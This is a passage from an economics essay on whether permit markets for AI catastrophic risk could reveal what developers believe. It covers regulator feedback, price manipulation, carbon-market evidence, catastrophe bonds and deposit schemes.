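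Bids and offers rose roughly one for one with the students' true costs in the sealed auctions, but had almost no relation to them in continuous trading. Twelve trades a round would have been enough to move the permits to the students who needed them most, but the continuous traders made 46 on average. In about 40% of these trades, a student bought a permit for more than it saved them in costs, or sold one for less than it would have saved them. Prices also varied more than in the sealed auctions.

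Some of this difference is harmless, because a trader who can see the going price has no need to reveal what a permit is worth to it. The market price can be accurate even if individual bids are not. But an outsider would learn more about each developer's costs from the bids in a sealed auction than from a record of continuous trades.

A regulator could also remove the reason for shading bids by using Vickrey pricing. Each winner pays what its rivals had bid for the permits it took from them, so its own bid affects how many permits it gets but not the price it pays. Dormady and Healy note that such an auction would give permits to the firms that value them most, provided the regulator keeps the revenue. In the example with five equal developers, each would pay an average of $43.75 million for each of its five permits and would have no reason to hide that the fifth was worth $50 million. An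 outsider would need to see the bids to learn that value, because the average payment would still be below it. The rule would not stop collusion, since developers could all pay less by agreeing to bid low.

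## What happens once regulators or investors act on the price?

If permit prices carried useful information, regulators and investors would act on them. Traders would try to predict those actions, and their predictions would affect the price. This could make it harder to infer from the price what developers believe about catastrophic risk.

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses this problem for the securities of troubled companies and banks. Suppose a supervisor wants to rescue any bank whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $50, and a rescue adds $20 to their value. If traders know that a bank's shares would be worth $40 without help, they expect a rescue and pay $60. They also pay $60 for a healthier bank's shares that would be worth $60 without help. The supervisor therefore can't tell from a price of $60 whether a bank needs rescuing.

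### Two levels of danger, one price

Bond and colleagues don't discuss permits, but the same problem could arise if an AI regulator loosened the cap whenever permits became very expensive. Developers A, B and C paid $40 million a permit when their plans carried 180 units of assessed risk and the cap was 100. In that market, the price moves by $1 million for every two permits added or withdrawn.

Suppose inspectors settle the assessments only at the end of the year, but the developers already know what the inspectors will find. The regulator thinks a price above $60 million would harm the industry too much, so it plans to issue 40 extra permits if the price would otherwise go that high.

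| Assessed risk that inspectors will find, before abatement | Price if the cap stays at 100 | Planned response | Price if traders expect the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units | $50 million | None | $50 million |
| 240 units | $70 million | 40 extra permits | $50 million |

An outsider would see a price of $50 million in both cases, but the developers would end the year with 100 units of assessed risk in the first and 140 in the second.

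A regulator that saw only the price could not carry out this plan. If the price were the same in both cases, the regulator would have to make the same choice in both. Permits would then be worth $20 million more in the more dangerous case, so the prices would differ. But if the prices differed, the regulator could tell the cases apart and issue extra permits only in the more dangerous one, which would make the prices equal again.

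Bond and colleagues prove that no rational expectations equilibrium exists when the decision maker has too little information of its own. They suggest that trade would break down over part of the range, because dealers would lose money by quoting a price.

Traders who expect the regulator to respond also have less reason to trade on what they know. Suppose one trader learns that the total will be 240 units while everyone else expects 200. If the cap stayed the same, the trader could buy permits at $50 million and sell them for $70 million. But if the regulator will find out and issue 40 more permits, the price will stay at $50 million and the trader will gain nothing.

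*Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) finds that a government that learns from prices can discourage speculators from trading on their information. *Feedback Effects and the Limits to Arbitrage* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2012) finds a similar effect in company shares. When traders sell on bad news, managers learn of the problem and may fix it, which makes the sale less profitable. Share prices therefore reflect bad news more slowly than good news.

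### What else the regulator would need to know

The regulator could still learn from the price if its own inspections were accurate enough. In the example, totals of 200 and 240 units produce the same price, so the price narrows the possibilities to those two. If inspectors' early estimates are never off by more than 15 units, an estimate will be at most 215 in the safer case and at least 225 in the more dangerous one, and the regulator can tell which is right. If the estimates can be off by as much as 25 units, an estimate of 220 fits both.

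In Bond and colleagues' model, the decision maker can act as it wishes only if its largest possible error is less than half the effect of its intervention, or 20 units here. Just below that limit, the market may still settle into a pattern where the decision maker misreads the price, intervening too often if it watches a company's shares and too rarely if it watches the debt. Market prices therefore work best for a regulator that already knows a good deal, so they suit AI poorly as long as inspectors have no settled way to measure the danger.

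Bond and colleagues consider several remedies. Watching the prices of both shares and debt prevents the misreadings, as does publishing the decision maker's findings before trading starts, but neither helps a decision maker whose own information is poor. Publication could also backfire, because a bank may give less access to a supervisor who makes everything public. AI developers might react similarly, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of its research.

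A prediction market on the regulator's decision is more promising because, in theory, it solves the problem no matter how little the regulator knows. A contract that pays $1 if the regulator issues extra permits would be worth nothing when the total is 200 and $1 when it is 240. Anyone who saw both that price and the permit price could tell the two cases apart.

A rule based on the price does not solve this problem, because there may be no price consistent with the rule. Suppose the regulator promises to issue 40 extra permits only when the price exceeds $60 million. With a total of 240 units and no extra permits, the price would be $70 million, so the regulator would have to issue them. But issuing them would lower the price to $50 million, where the rule does not allow extra permits.

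A regulator could avoid this loop by offering unlimited permits at $60 million each. The price would then stay at $60 million for any total above 220 units, but outsiders could tell how far the total exceeded 220 from the number of extra permits sold. If the total were 240, for example, developers would abate 120 units and buy 20 extra permits.

Economists have tested some of these ideas in the laboratory, using bonds that convert into shares when a bank gets into trouble. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital Triggering Mechanisms* (Davis, Prescott and Korenok, 2011) compared three ways to decide on conversion. In the first, the bonds converted automatically when the share price reached a fixed level. In the second, participants playing regulators decided after seeing the share price. In the third, the regulators also saw a prediction market on whether conversion would happen.

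Prices were more informative with the fixed trigger or the prediction market than with regulators who saw only the share price. But conversion errors were common under all three arrangements, including the prediction market, which solves the problem in theory. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013), a later version of the study, also reports errors with the fixed trigger and with regulators who relied on prices alone.

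### Responses that push the price further

Some responses would push the price further in the direction the news had already moved it. If developers' fears raise the price and the regulator then tightens the cap, the price rises again. Bond and colleagues show that in such cases two different states need not produce the same price, so the decision maker can still learn from it. This helps Lemoine's argument that permit prices could reflect bets on future rules.

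But a reinforcing response can also make a mistake look correct. Suppose a regulator takes a falling price as reassurance and cuts back its inspections. In the earlier example of a hidden flaw, reducing the inspectors' chance of finding it from 50% to 10% would lower the permit price from $5.0 million to $2.3 million. The regulator may then think it was right, although the flaw is still there and is now more likely to be missed.

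Reinforcing responses also let traders profit by misleading the regulator. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, study a trader who has no private information about a company but sells its shares. The company's managers take the lower price as a sign that a planned investment is bad, and cancel it. If the investment was good, the company is now worth less, so the trader can buy the shares back cheaply. Buying shares to encourage a bad investment would not work as well, because the mistake would reduce the value of the shares the trader had bought.

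With permits, buying could be the profitable trade. Suppose a regulator reads a price of $50 million as a sign of alarm. An outsider with no knowledge of AI buys 20 bankable permits, which raises the price from $40 million to $50 million. If all trades happen at the higher price, the 20 permits cost $1 billion. The regulator then cuts next year's supply so that permits sell for $60 million, and the outsider sells its 20 for $1.2 billion. If the regulator had ignored the price, the saved permits would have added to next year's normal supply and lowered the price to $30 million, and the outsider would have lost $400 million. This trade cannot succeed in Lemoine's own model, because the regulator learns about the harm from a source other than the market.

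### Who would want to move the price?

A manipulator may also accept a loss on its trades to gain something elsewhere. The next table shows what it would cost to move the price by $10 million in the market of A, B and C, with 50 free permits for A.

| Who | Aim | Direction | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | A looser cap next year | Up, to $50 million | Refuses to sell its 10 spare permits | $50 million |
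| Developer A | To reassure investors and customers | Down, to $30 million | Sells 20 permits instead of 10 and abates more | $250 million |
| An outsider | To slow AI development | Up, to $50 million | Buys 20 permits and leaves them unused | $1 billion |

The first manipulation is cheap because A can use the permits it keeps, so it gives up only the profit from selling them at $40 million. If the regulator takes the high price as a sign that the cap is too strict and issues 120 permits next year, 60 of them to A, A's total bill falls by $250 million. Two companies that wanted a looser cap could share the cost.

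The second trick would be profitable if a low permit price persuaded investors that safety was cheap and the danger was under control. If A is worth $1 trillion, a 0.025% rise in its value would cover the $250 million. Investors might not react that way, since greater fear can also lower bids. A would also have to cut its own assessed risk from 40 units to 30, though B and C would use the permits it sold.

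The outsider pays the most because it has no other use for permits. Its purchase directly reduces the risk available to developers that year by 20 units, but if the regulator responds to the high price by issuing 20 more permits, the purchase achieves nothing. The outsider would need to know how the regulator interprets the price to tell whether buying would slow AI development at all.

Investors could also distort the price by watching who trades. Suppose A discovers in March that inspectors will add 20 units to its assessed risk, which will raise the permit price from $40 million to $50 million once everyone knows. A could save up to $200 million by buying 20 permits early. But if investors notice the purchases, guess the reason and mark A's shares down by 0.1%, its owners lose $1 billion. A would do better to wait, and its bad news would stay out of the permit price. Anonymous trading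 would help, though people might guess who was buying because there are only a few large developers.

### Los Angeles's smog permits

Electricity companies in California may have deliberately driven up a permit price. Since 1994, regulators in the Los Angeles area have capped emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Each permit, called a credit, covers one pound of emissions in a given year. The average price of a credit for the year 2000 rose from $2.25 in 1999 to $21.11 in 2000.

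In *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*, Kolstad and Wolak (2003) explain how a company could gain by paying more for credits. California's wholesale market usually had a single electricity price for the whole state, set by the most expensive plant in use. When electricity prices soared in 2000, companies needed to justify their high bids, and they could do so by citing the high price of credits.

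Some plants emitted five pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, which required about $11 worth of credits at the 1999 price and about $106 worth at the 2000 price. If such a plant set the electricity price, its owner could justify raising that price by roughly $94 per megawatt-hour and collect the increase on the output of all the owner's plants. Costs rose by less than $2 per megawatt-hour at a clean plant that emitted a tenth of a pound, and a plant outside the area needed no credits.

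The companies that stood to gain most had some plants inside the area and others outside. Kolstad and Wolak find that these companies paid 21% to 27% more than other buyers for 2000 credits and 25% to 30% more for 2001 credits. They paid no more than others for earlier years' credits. The average trade also shrank, from 134,000 credits in 1998 to 11,900 in 2001, which would make sense if some buyers mainly wanted a few expensive purchases to point to.

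Companies also ran their dirtiest plants more than a simulation of a competitive market predicted. If they had treated credits as a real cost, high credit prices should have led them to run those plants less.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Credits had exceeded actual emissions until 1999, so a real shortage must explain part of the price increase. A company that needed credits urgently during an electricity crisis might also have paid more than a patient buyer without meaning to raise the price.

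An AI developer could gain from expensive permits in a similar way if its rivals needed more of them. Suppose it needs 10 permits for its next model and a competitor needs 40. A $10 million increase in the permit price costs the developer $100 million and the competitor $400 million. If the competitor then raises its prices or cancels its model, the developer may earn back more than it lost. An outsider who took the permit price as a measure of the cost of safety could not see this motive.

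### How long does a false price last?

Betting markets have sometimes corrected manipulation quickly. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines two apparent attacks on TradeSports, an online market where people bet on the 2004 American presidential election. On 15 October, one trader's sales drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 points to 10 in about three minutes. The effect was no longer statistically detectable three minutes after the attack ended. An attack in September lowered the price by 13 points, and the effect took about 45 minutes to fade.

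Rhode and Strumpf found the same pattern in New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, where party operatives bet openly and newspapers often accused them of trying to make their candidates look stronger. Prices returned to near their earlier levels within days. In 2000 Rhode and Strumpf ran their own test by placing random bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, an academic prediction market. The bets made up about 2% of all trading, and the price changes they caused usually disappeared within a few hours.

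A brief price change can still be useful to a manipulator. The October attack attracted wide press coverage and involved about $20,000, compared with about $200,000 for a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal*. A regulator that loosened its cap after one day of high permit prices would be an even better target.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with effects that lasted far longer. Rasooly and Rozzi chose 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users bet with a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. The questions covered politics, war and sport, and many were about the progress of AI. They randomly raised each market's price by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or left it alone, then compared the raised markets with the lowered ones.

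| Time since the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the manipulation undone |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests two reasons why prices didn't fully recover. Traders dislike risk, so they bet only part of their money against a price they think is wrong. They may also take the new price as evidence and revise their estimates. In simulations where traders adopted the market price as their own estimate, the effect of the manipulation never faded.

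The markets were small, with an average of 27 traders, and the experimenters skipped any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. After a week, prices had reversed 33% of the change in markets with an above-median number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. They had reversed 47% on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, compared with 23% on the others, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weaker. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test with 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. Prices moved back towards their old levels, but a gap remained on each of the six days with complete data.

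Market size probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. TradeSports had more than $15 million in bets on the election, and bettors could compare its price with opinion polls and other markets. The size of the attack may matter too, because a five-point change could easily be a response to news, whereas a fall of 44 points in three minutes looks suspicious.

By these standards, an AI permit market looks vulnerable. It might have five serious buyers, and if only one developer knew about a hazard, traders would have no outside estimate to check the price against. High permit prices might not protect the market. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price change of a given size to last longer when much more money is at stake, because reversing it would be expensive and traders would assume that anyone who spent so much knew something.

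### Would anyone correct a permit price?

Manipulators can even improve a market if they attract traders who bet against them. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who trades at bad prices, which gives informed traders a chance to profit. More people then find it worthwhile to become informed, and the price can become more accurate on average. Other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants, but they allow for the direction they expect the manipulator to push it. If everyone knew that AI developers wanted a looser cap, traders could likewise discount some of the developers' buying.

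The laboratory evidence is less reassuring. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) disputes the view that prediction markets withstand manipulation. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) found that participants playing managers underused market prices when manipulators were present. Managers who wrongly suspected manipulation also trusted the market less and chose worse policies. An AI regulator that knew how much developers could gain by manipulating the permit price might ignore it even when it was accurate.

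Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on informed opponents who can trade freely. A regulator could let anyone buy permits, as the American sulphur dioxide market did, but that would mainly help correct a price that was too low. If A pushed the price up, an outsider who thought it was too high would have no permits to sell. On Manifold, someone who thinks a price is too high can bet that the event won't happen. An AI permit market would need something similar, such as futures contracts that let outsiders promise to deliver permits later.

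Those opponents would also need a lot of money, because reversing the outsider's purchase in the table would mean supplying 20 permits at $40 million to $50 million each. If A kept refusing to sell, an outsider who had promised to deliver permits might have to buy them from A at whatever price A asked. Banks and hedge funds could afford this, but they would be betting against companies that knew their own plans and could influence the final price.

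In a prediction market, traders betting against a manipulator can also wait for the event to settle the bet. Permit traders could partly do the same, because the inspectors' figures would determine what a spare permit was worth at the end of the year. A trader could therefore profit from a manipulated price by correctly predicting those figures, but not by correctly judging a danger that the trader expected the inspectors to miss.

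## Could an observer separate beliefs from costs with other evidence?

An observer would have to work out several unknowns from a single permit price. A developer's bid depends on its expected profits, the losses it would bear in a catastrophe and its guesses about future rules, and a large developer may bid less than a permit is worth to it. The observer could also look at trades in permits for later years and at whether developers save any of this year's permits. A regulator could try to compare what each developer gives up for its last unit of abatement.

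### Four changes compared

Developers A, B and C again start with 180 units of assessed risk and share a cap of 100, so the clearing price is $40 million when they ignore their own losses. The next table shows how four changes would affect this market. The spot price is the price of a permit that developers can use now.

The market runs for two years, with the same cap each year and no interest. Developers can save permits but cannot borrow next year's. Each change happens on its own, and changes in costs, fear and bidding last for both years. Each developer fears only the losses it would suffer from its own model. In the last row, A must buy all its permits, while B and C take the price as given.

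| Change | Spot price | Price of a permit for next year | Permits saved | Gap between highest and lowest marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $40 million | 0 | $0 |
| Abatement becomes 25% dearer | Up to $50 million | Up to $50 million | 0 | $0 |
| Every developer fears an extra $10 million of its own losses per unit | Down to $30 million | Down to $30 million | 0 | $0 |
| Developers expect a cap of 60 next year | Up to $50 million | Up to $50 million | 20 | $0 |
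| A shades its bids | Down to $26.7 million | Down to $26.7 million | 0 | $26.7 million |

More expensive abatement and a tighter future cap raise prices by the same amount, but only the tighter cap gives developers a reason to save permits. However, saving permits doesn't always mean that developers expect a tighter cap. If they expected abatement to become two-thirds more expensive next year under an unchanged cap, they would also pay $50 million and save 20 permits. The observer could tell that they expected next year to be harder, but not whether they were worried about the rules or the costs.

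As in the earlier examples, shared fear looks like cheaper abatement. A new safeguard that cut every developer's marginal abatement cost by a quarter would produce the same figures as the row for fear, but the marginal costs would differ. With the safeguard, the last unit of abatement costs $30 million, the same as a permit. With shared fear, it costs $40 million, even though a $30 million permit would have covered it. Developers bear the extra $10 million because of their fear, so an observer who knew their marginal costs could calculate that amount.

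If only A is afraid, its fear looks like bid shading. Suppose A bids honestly but subtracts $26.7 million a unit for its own expected losses. The price falls to $26.7 million, A uses about 27 permits, and its marginal cost is $26.7 million higher than B's and C's. These figures would be the same if A were unafraid and shaded its bids. To tell the two cases apart, the observer would need evidence of A's motives, such as whether A behaves the same way when it isn't buying permits and so can't save money by lowering the price.

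Changes in costs and beliefs can also cancel out. If abatement became 25% more expensive and every developer also came to fear an extra $10 million of losses per unit, every figure in the table would stay the same.

The price of permits for next year mainly helps an observer distinguish temporary changes from lasting ones. If abatement became more expensive this year only, the spot price would rise to $50 million and next year's price would stay at $40 million. If developers instead expected a looser cap of 120 next year, next year's price would fall to $30 million, but the spot price would stay at $40 million because nobody could borrow next year's extra permits to use this year.

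This clue disappears once developers hold saved permits. Borri, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets*, derive the usual rule for a market without frictions: while firms are saving permits, today's price equals the price they expect later, after allowing for interest. Today's price can be higher only when the saved permits have run out. Until then, the two prices move together, and an observer learns almost nothing new from the second.

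### The most useful figure is the hardest to get

Marginal costs would be the best evidence of how much developers fear a catastrophe, but developers would have reasons to misreport them, as polluters did when the EPA surveyed them. Part of the cost is the profit a developer loses by delaying a model, which does not appear in any company's accounts.

Gaps in marginal cost can also arise without fear or shading, because some firms don't trade. Borri and colleagues find that in an average year about 37% of the companies regulated by the European carbon market made no trades. Many of them had received far too few or far too many permits. A quarter of them had received at most 75% of the permits they had to surrender that year, and another quarter had received at least 137%. Saving permits for later years explains some of this, but companies that didn't trade one year were 40 percentage points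 more likely than others not to trade the next, which suggests that many found trading not worth the effort.

Even a working permit market may not equalize firms' marginal costs. Meng and Thivierge (2025), in *Do Environmental Markets Improve Allocative Efficiency?*, used administrative data to test whether two American markets had moved pollution to the firms that could use it best. Efficiency improved by 3.3 percentage points a year in the Los Angeles smog market, but they detected no change in an eastern market for nitrogen oxides. An observer who found unequal marginal costs among AI developers would therefore first have to rule out slow adjustment in the market before considering other explanations.

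### Isolating news about the rules

Economists have had the most success separating out the effect of rule changes on permit prices. In *Carbon Pricing and Inflation Expectations*, Bauer, Känzig and Rudebusch (2026) collected 152 announcements between 2008 and 2024 that affected the supply of European permits. They compared the price of carbon futures at the end of the day of each announcement with the price on the previous trading day. The economy and the cost of abatement rarely change much overnight, so they attribute most of the price movement to the announcement. They also repeated the analysis without days when other important news came out.

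The table gives four of the largest movements. Bauer and colleagues express each as a percentage of the wholesale electricity price, because carbon prices were so low in some years that even a small change would be a large percentage of them.

| Date | News | Price movement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2013 | European Parliament rejects a plan to postpone permit sales | −1.3% |
| 12 May 2021 | A count of surplus permits triggers a cut of 378 million in auctions | +1.3% |
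| 21 June 2023 | New auction calendar adds permits | −1.5% |
| 21 December 2023 | Calendar for 2024 clarifies supply | +1.3% |

An observer of an AI permit market could use this method to learn how strongly the price responds to news about rules. But the method measures changes on particular days, so it cannot show how much of a $40 million price is due to rules that traders already expect. It also needs many announcements, and the European market produced only about nine a year.

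An AI regulator's announcements might also be harder to interpret than a European auction calendar, which contains no news about how harmful carbon dioxide is. If the regulator tightened its cap because inspectors had found a dangerous ability in a new model, developers would learn about the rule and the danger at once. Their greater fear would lower the price while the tighter cap raised it, and the observer would see only the net effect.

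### Using a third measurement

Two causes that have the same effect on prices may affect something else differently. In *The Drivers of Emission Reductions in the European Carbon Market*, Bjørnland, Cross and Kapfhammer (2024) used industrial output to distinguish such causes. They studied monthly emissions, permit prices and output in 19 countries from 2005 to 2021. They assumed which way each kind of shock would move the three series, then estimated how large the movements were. The next table gives the immediate effects of shocks that each reduce emissions by 1%.

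| Shock | Permit price | Industrial output |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter supply of permits | Up €1.35 | Down 0.68% |
| Shift to low-carbon production | Down €1.21 | Up |
| Industrial slump | Down €1.21 | Down 1.18% |

The permit price falls in both a slump and a shift to cleaner production, but output falls in a slump and rises in a shift to cleaner production. Using this difference, Bjørnland and colleagues estimate that tighter permit supply had reduced emissions by 46% by the end of 2021 and the shift to low-carbon production by another 21%, while industrial growth had raised them by 15%. They measure these changes in logarithms, so the three figures add up to the total.

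The study labels everything that supply and industrial activity don't explain as the shift to low-carbon production. This includes better technology, subsidies, and customers who choose greener products because they worry about the climate. So the study separates costs and beliefs from rules and economic growth, but it doesn't separate costs from beliefs.

Spending on safety might help an observer separate beliefs from costs in an AI market. In the example above, A, B and C together give up $1.6 billion a year on abatement. A safeguard that made abatement 25% cheaper would lower this to $1.2 billion, but a shared fear that had the same effect on the permit price would leave it at $1.6 billion. The observer would still have to decide what counts as safety spending and estimate the lost profits that make up the rest of the cost.

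### Subtracting the cost

An observer could also estimate what the price would be if only costs and known rules mattered, then attribute any difference from the actual price to beliefs. Sitarz, Pahle and colleagues (2024), in *EU carbon prices signal high policy credibility and farsighted actors*, did this for the European market, where the price rose from less than €10 a ton in 2017 to more than €80 in 2021. The EU had tightened its cap in the meantime, but they doubted that scarcity alone could explain such a large increase.

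Sitarz and colleagues calculated permit prices using a detailed model of Europe's power plants and simpler cost curves for industry. They compared the prices expected if firms look only ten years ahead and revise their plans every five years with those expected if firms plan for the whole transition to clean energy. Actual prices before 2018 were closer to the model's prices for short-sighted firms. The later prices of €20–30, and then €70–90, matched its prices for farsighted firms. The researchers conclude that the reforms probably convinced firms that the EU would enforce its distant targets.

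They also tested whether outside investors could have caused the rise. If investors had bought 5% of auctioned permits while other firms remained short-sighted, the 2025 price would have been less than €10 higher. In another simulation, a crisis destroys firms' trust in the long-term cap, and the price falls below €30.

This comes close to what an observer of AI permits would want to do, but it recovers a belief about policy rather than about catastrophic risk. It also depends on the cost model being right, because the observer would mistake any cost the model leaves out for a belief. Engineers know roughly what it costs to replace a coal plant with wind turbines, but nobody has a comparable model for making an AI system less likely to cause a catastrophe. A large error in such a model could hide any plausible level of fear.

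Even in Europe's carbon market, it can be unclear why permit prices change. Michael Pahle, quoted by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, warned that prices may fall because cutting emissions has become cheaper or because firms find the long-term cap less credible. He suspected that lost credibility had caused a recent fall.

### Watching who trades

An observer might learn more from who buys the permits. *Inefficiencies of Carbon Trading Markets* attributed the well-timed trades of about 10% of firms to private information. The same researchers have since replaced it with their more cautious 2026 study of 2.8 million transactions from 2005 to 2022, which finds that about 10% of firms trade more than four times as many permits as they have to surrender.

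Borri and colleagues compare regulated firms' monthly net purchases from banks and other outside traders with later price changes. A typical increase in net purchases was followed by prices about 6 percentage points higher over the next month and 19 points higher over three months. Prices were predicted only by the purchases of firms that traded frequently, which fits the idea that a few active firms knew something about future scarcity.

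The effect has weakened as the market has matured. Without the trial phase of 2005 to 2007, the three-month effect is less than half as large, and the estimates from 2013 onwards are smaller still and too imprecise to rely on. Copying the firms' net purchases each month and valuing them three months later would have produced a gain of about €13 billion, or 3.8% of the value traded. Borri and colleagues stress that this is a hindsight calculation, not an estimate of anyone's actual profits.

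Borri and colleagues also find a regular price increase that has little to do with anyone's beliefs about harm. European firms had to surrender their permits by the end of April, and their net purchases that month were about 18 times as large as in a typical month. From 2009 to 2022, the price rose by an average of 8.6% in April. Borri and colleagues attribute this mainly to firms that put off trading and then have to buy from dealers with limited capacity to supply them. In their simulations, giving four groups of firms different deadlines cuts the price premium in the deadline month by about 58% and the extra amount that late buyers pay by about 41%. A jump in the price of AI permits just before a deadline could likewise result from procrastination.

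A public record of trades might therefore help, especially if it showed which developers were buying permits long before they needed them. But the European registry publishes transactions only after three years, which would be far too late for a warning about AI. Faster publication might discourage developers from buying early, because investors would see the purchases.

More outside traders would not necessarily make the price easier to interpret, because they may trade for different reasons. In *Real Effects of Carbon Financialization*, Chen (2024) distinguishes speculators, who trade on information about supply and demand, from investors who buy permits to offset risks elsewhere. Chen tells them apart by how they respond when carbon futures become more expensive relative to permits for immediate delivery, since a speculator can then profit by buying permits and selling futures. When the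 gap widened by 1%, firms specialising in carbon trading increased their demand for permits by 4%, and investment banks by 0.8%. Large commodity traders showed no significant response.

The traders who responded most were also likely to have the least capital. Chen finds that carbon prices became less informative as more financial traders entered the market, based partly on how slowly prices absorbed news. Firms with little information of their own then cut their emissions less efficiently. Chen concludes that the market needs more speculation, but the link between financial traders and less informative prices is a correlation and could have other causes.

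In an AI permit market, a fund that owned shares in developers might buy permits as protection, because stricter rules would lower the value of its shares and raise the price of permits. It might pay $45 million for a permit it expected to be worth $40 million. An observer who took the price as the fund's forecast of the permit's value would overestimate that forecast by $5 million, even though nobody had misjudged or hidden anything.

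### Catastrophe bonds

A regulator could encourage trade in contracts that pay when something observable happens, instead of trying to infer beliefs from the permit price. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose AI catastrophe bonds, modelled on the bonds insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a specified disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which helps pay for the damage.

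The bond could pay out when a court awards damages, when total industry losses from AI pass a threshold, or when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission. Courts are accurate but slow. A measurable event allows faster payment, but someone has to choose one that reliably indicates a catastrophe.

Reti and Weil suppose that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year. They would demand much more than 2% for taking the risk, so the coupon is

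coupon = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

Existing catastrophe bonds have usually had a multiple between 2 and 5. Reti and Weil assume 4 to 6 for AI because the risk is new and hard to model, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could then together buy $350 million to $500 million of cover.

An observer who saw a 12% coupon could not work out the expected loss without knowing the multiple. The expected loss is 2% if the multiple is 5, and 4% if it is 2. The multiple could also change while beliefs stayed the same. A disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably make AI shares crash, so investors who own many such shares would want a higher coupon. Others might accept a lower one because they had bet against AI shares and would profit from the crash. Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the danger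 might be greater than developers had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they did not understand the trigger.

The coupon would reflect the beliefs of investors, who know less than developers do. Reti and Weil would narrow this gap by making developers disclose risk data and submit to audits, and by adding to the coupon a surcharge based on an independent safety index. But the surcharge would provide no information beyond the index itself.

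The amount of cover a developer bought might reveal more. At a 12% coupon, $100 million of cover costs $12 million a year. A developer that thought the chance of a total loss was 2% would expect to get back only $2 million, so an unusually large purchase could mean that it was more worried than the investors. It could also mean that the developer was too short of cash to survive a lawsuit. The purchase would reveal nothing if regulators made cover compulsory, as Reti and Weil suggest they could.

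If the bonds traded alongside permits, their coupon could help an observer tell whether the permit price fell because developers became more afraid of a catastrophe or because safeguards became cheaper. A better safeguard should lower the coupon, while news of a dangerous flaw should raise it. This works only if investors hear about the flaw. If the developer kept it secret, the permit price would fall but the coupon would stay the same, and an observer might wrongly conclude that some unrelated cost had changed.

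### Bets between insurers

Vaniver, who criticised permit auctions for favouring the developers that expect the highest profits, has also proposed a market in which insurers bet against each other's estimates. In Vaniver's example, Alice wants to borrow a $1,000 camera and needs insurance in case she breaks it. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that she will, and Carol thinks there is a 9% chance. Alice chooses Bob, who charges $51. Her premium reflects only the most optimistic insurer's estimate, and Carol cannot profit from her belief that Bob's estimate is too low.

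Vaniver would require Bob to offer other insurers another $1,000 of contracts that pay out if the camera breaks, with $10 of them for sale at each percentage point of probability. Carol buys the $40 of contracts priced between 5% and 9% for $2.80. She expects them to pay $3.60, while Bob expects to pay out only $2, so both expect to profit. They could keep trading until the price settled near 7%. If Bob's policy tied Alice's premium to that price, she would pay about $70. She would still borrow the camera if it was worth $80 to her, but not if it was worth $60.

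These contracts pay out if the accident happens, and their price would combine the insurers' beliefs. Alice knows best how careful she is, but she reveals only whether using the camera is worth more to her than the premium. An AI developer would be in the same position. Letting developers buy the contracts would add their knowledge to the price, but it would also let them profit from an accident they could cause. Carol already has a small incentive to cause an accident, since she gains if the camera breaks.

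Vaniver called the idea half-baked and conceded that Bob might defeat it by buying the contracts himself. The scheme would also tie up a lot of money, because Bob has to set aside $2,000 for a $1,000 camera. An insurer would likewise need to set aside $20 billion for an AI accident that would cost $10 billion. If setting money aside costs 1% a year, that comes to $200 million. A 1-in-1,000 chance of the accident would add only $10 million to the expected payout. The premium would therefore mostly reflect the cost of capital, and doubling the probability of the accident would barely change it.

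### Deposits that depend on the damage

Lemoine's carbon shares make polluters part of the market. A firm that emits a ton of carbon dioxide pays a deposit and receives a share that it can sell. Each year, the regulator measures the damage climate change has done and refunds part of the deposit to whoever holds the share, refunding less when the damage is worse.

Suppose the deposit is $100 and the share sells for $60. Emitting the ton then costs the firm $40, which is also the market's estimate of the damage the ton will do. If traders become more pessimistic, the share might fall to $45, and the cost of emitting a ton would rise to $55 without any action by the regulator. Anyone who can remove a ton of carbon dioxide from the air for less than $55 could then buy a share, remove the carbon and reclaim the $100 deposit.

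The deposit has to be large, because the regulator cannot withhold more than the firm has paid. Lemoine's simulations suggest that a deposit of two to three times the estimated damage is about enough. Carbon shares also have an advantage over an ordinary prediction market, which may attract few traders, because each ton emitted creates another share that somebody has to own and value.

The share price reflects traders' forecasts of the regulator's measurements. Traders who dislike risk would probably pay less than the refunds they expect, because the refunds are smallest when climate damage is making people poorer. This would make them seem to expect more damage than they do. If they paid $50 for a share with expected refunds of $60, an observer would infer that they expected $50 of damage instead of $40.

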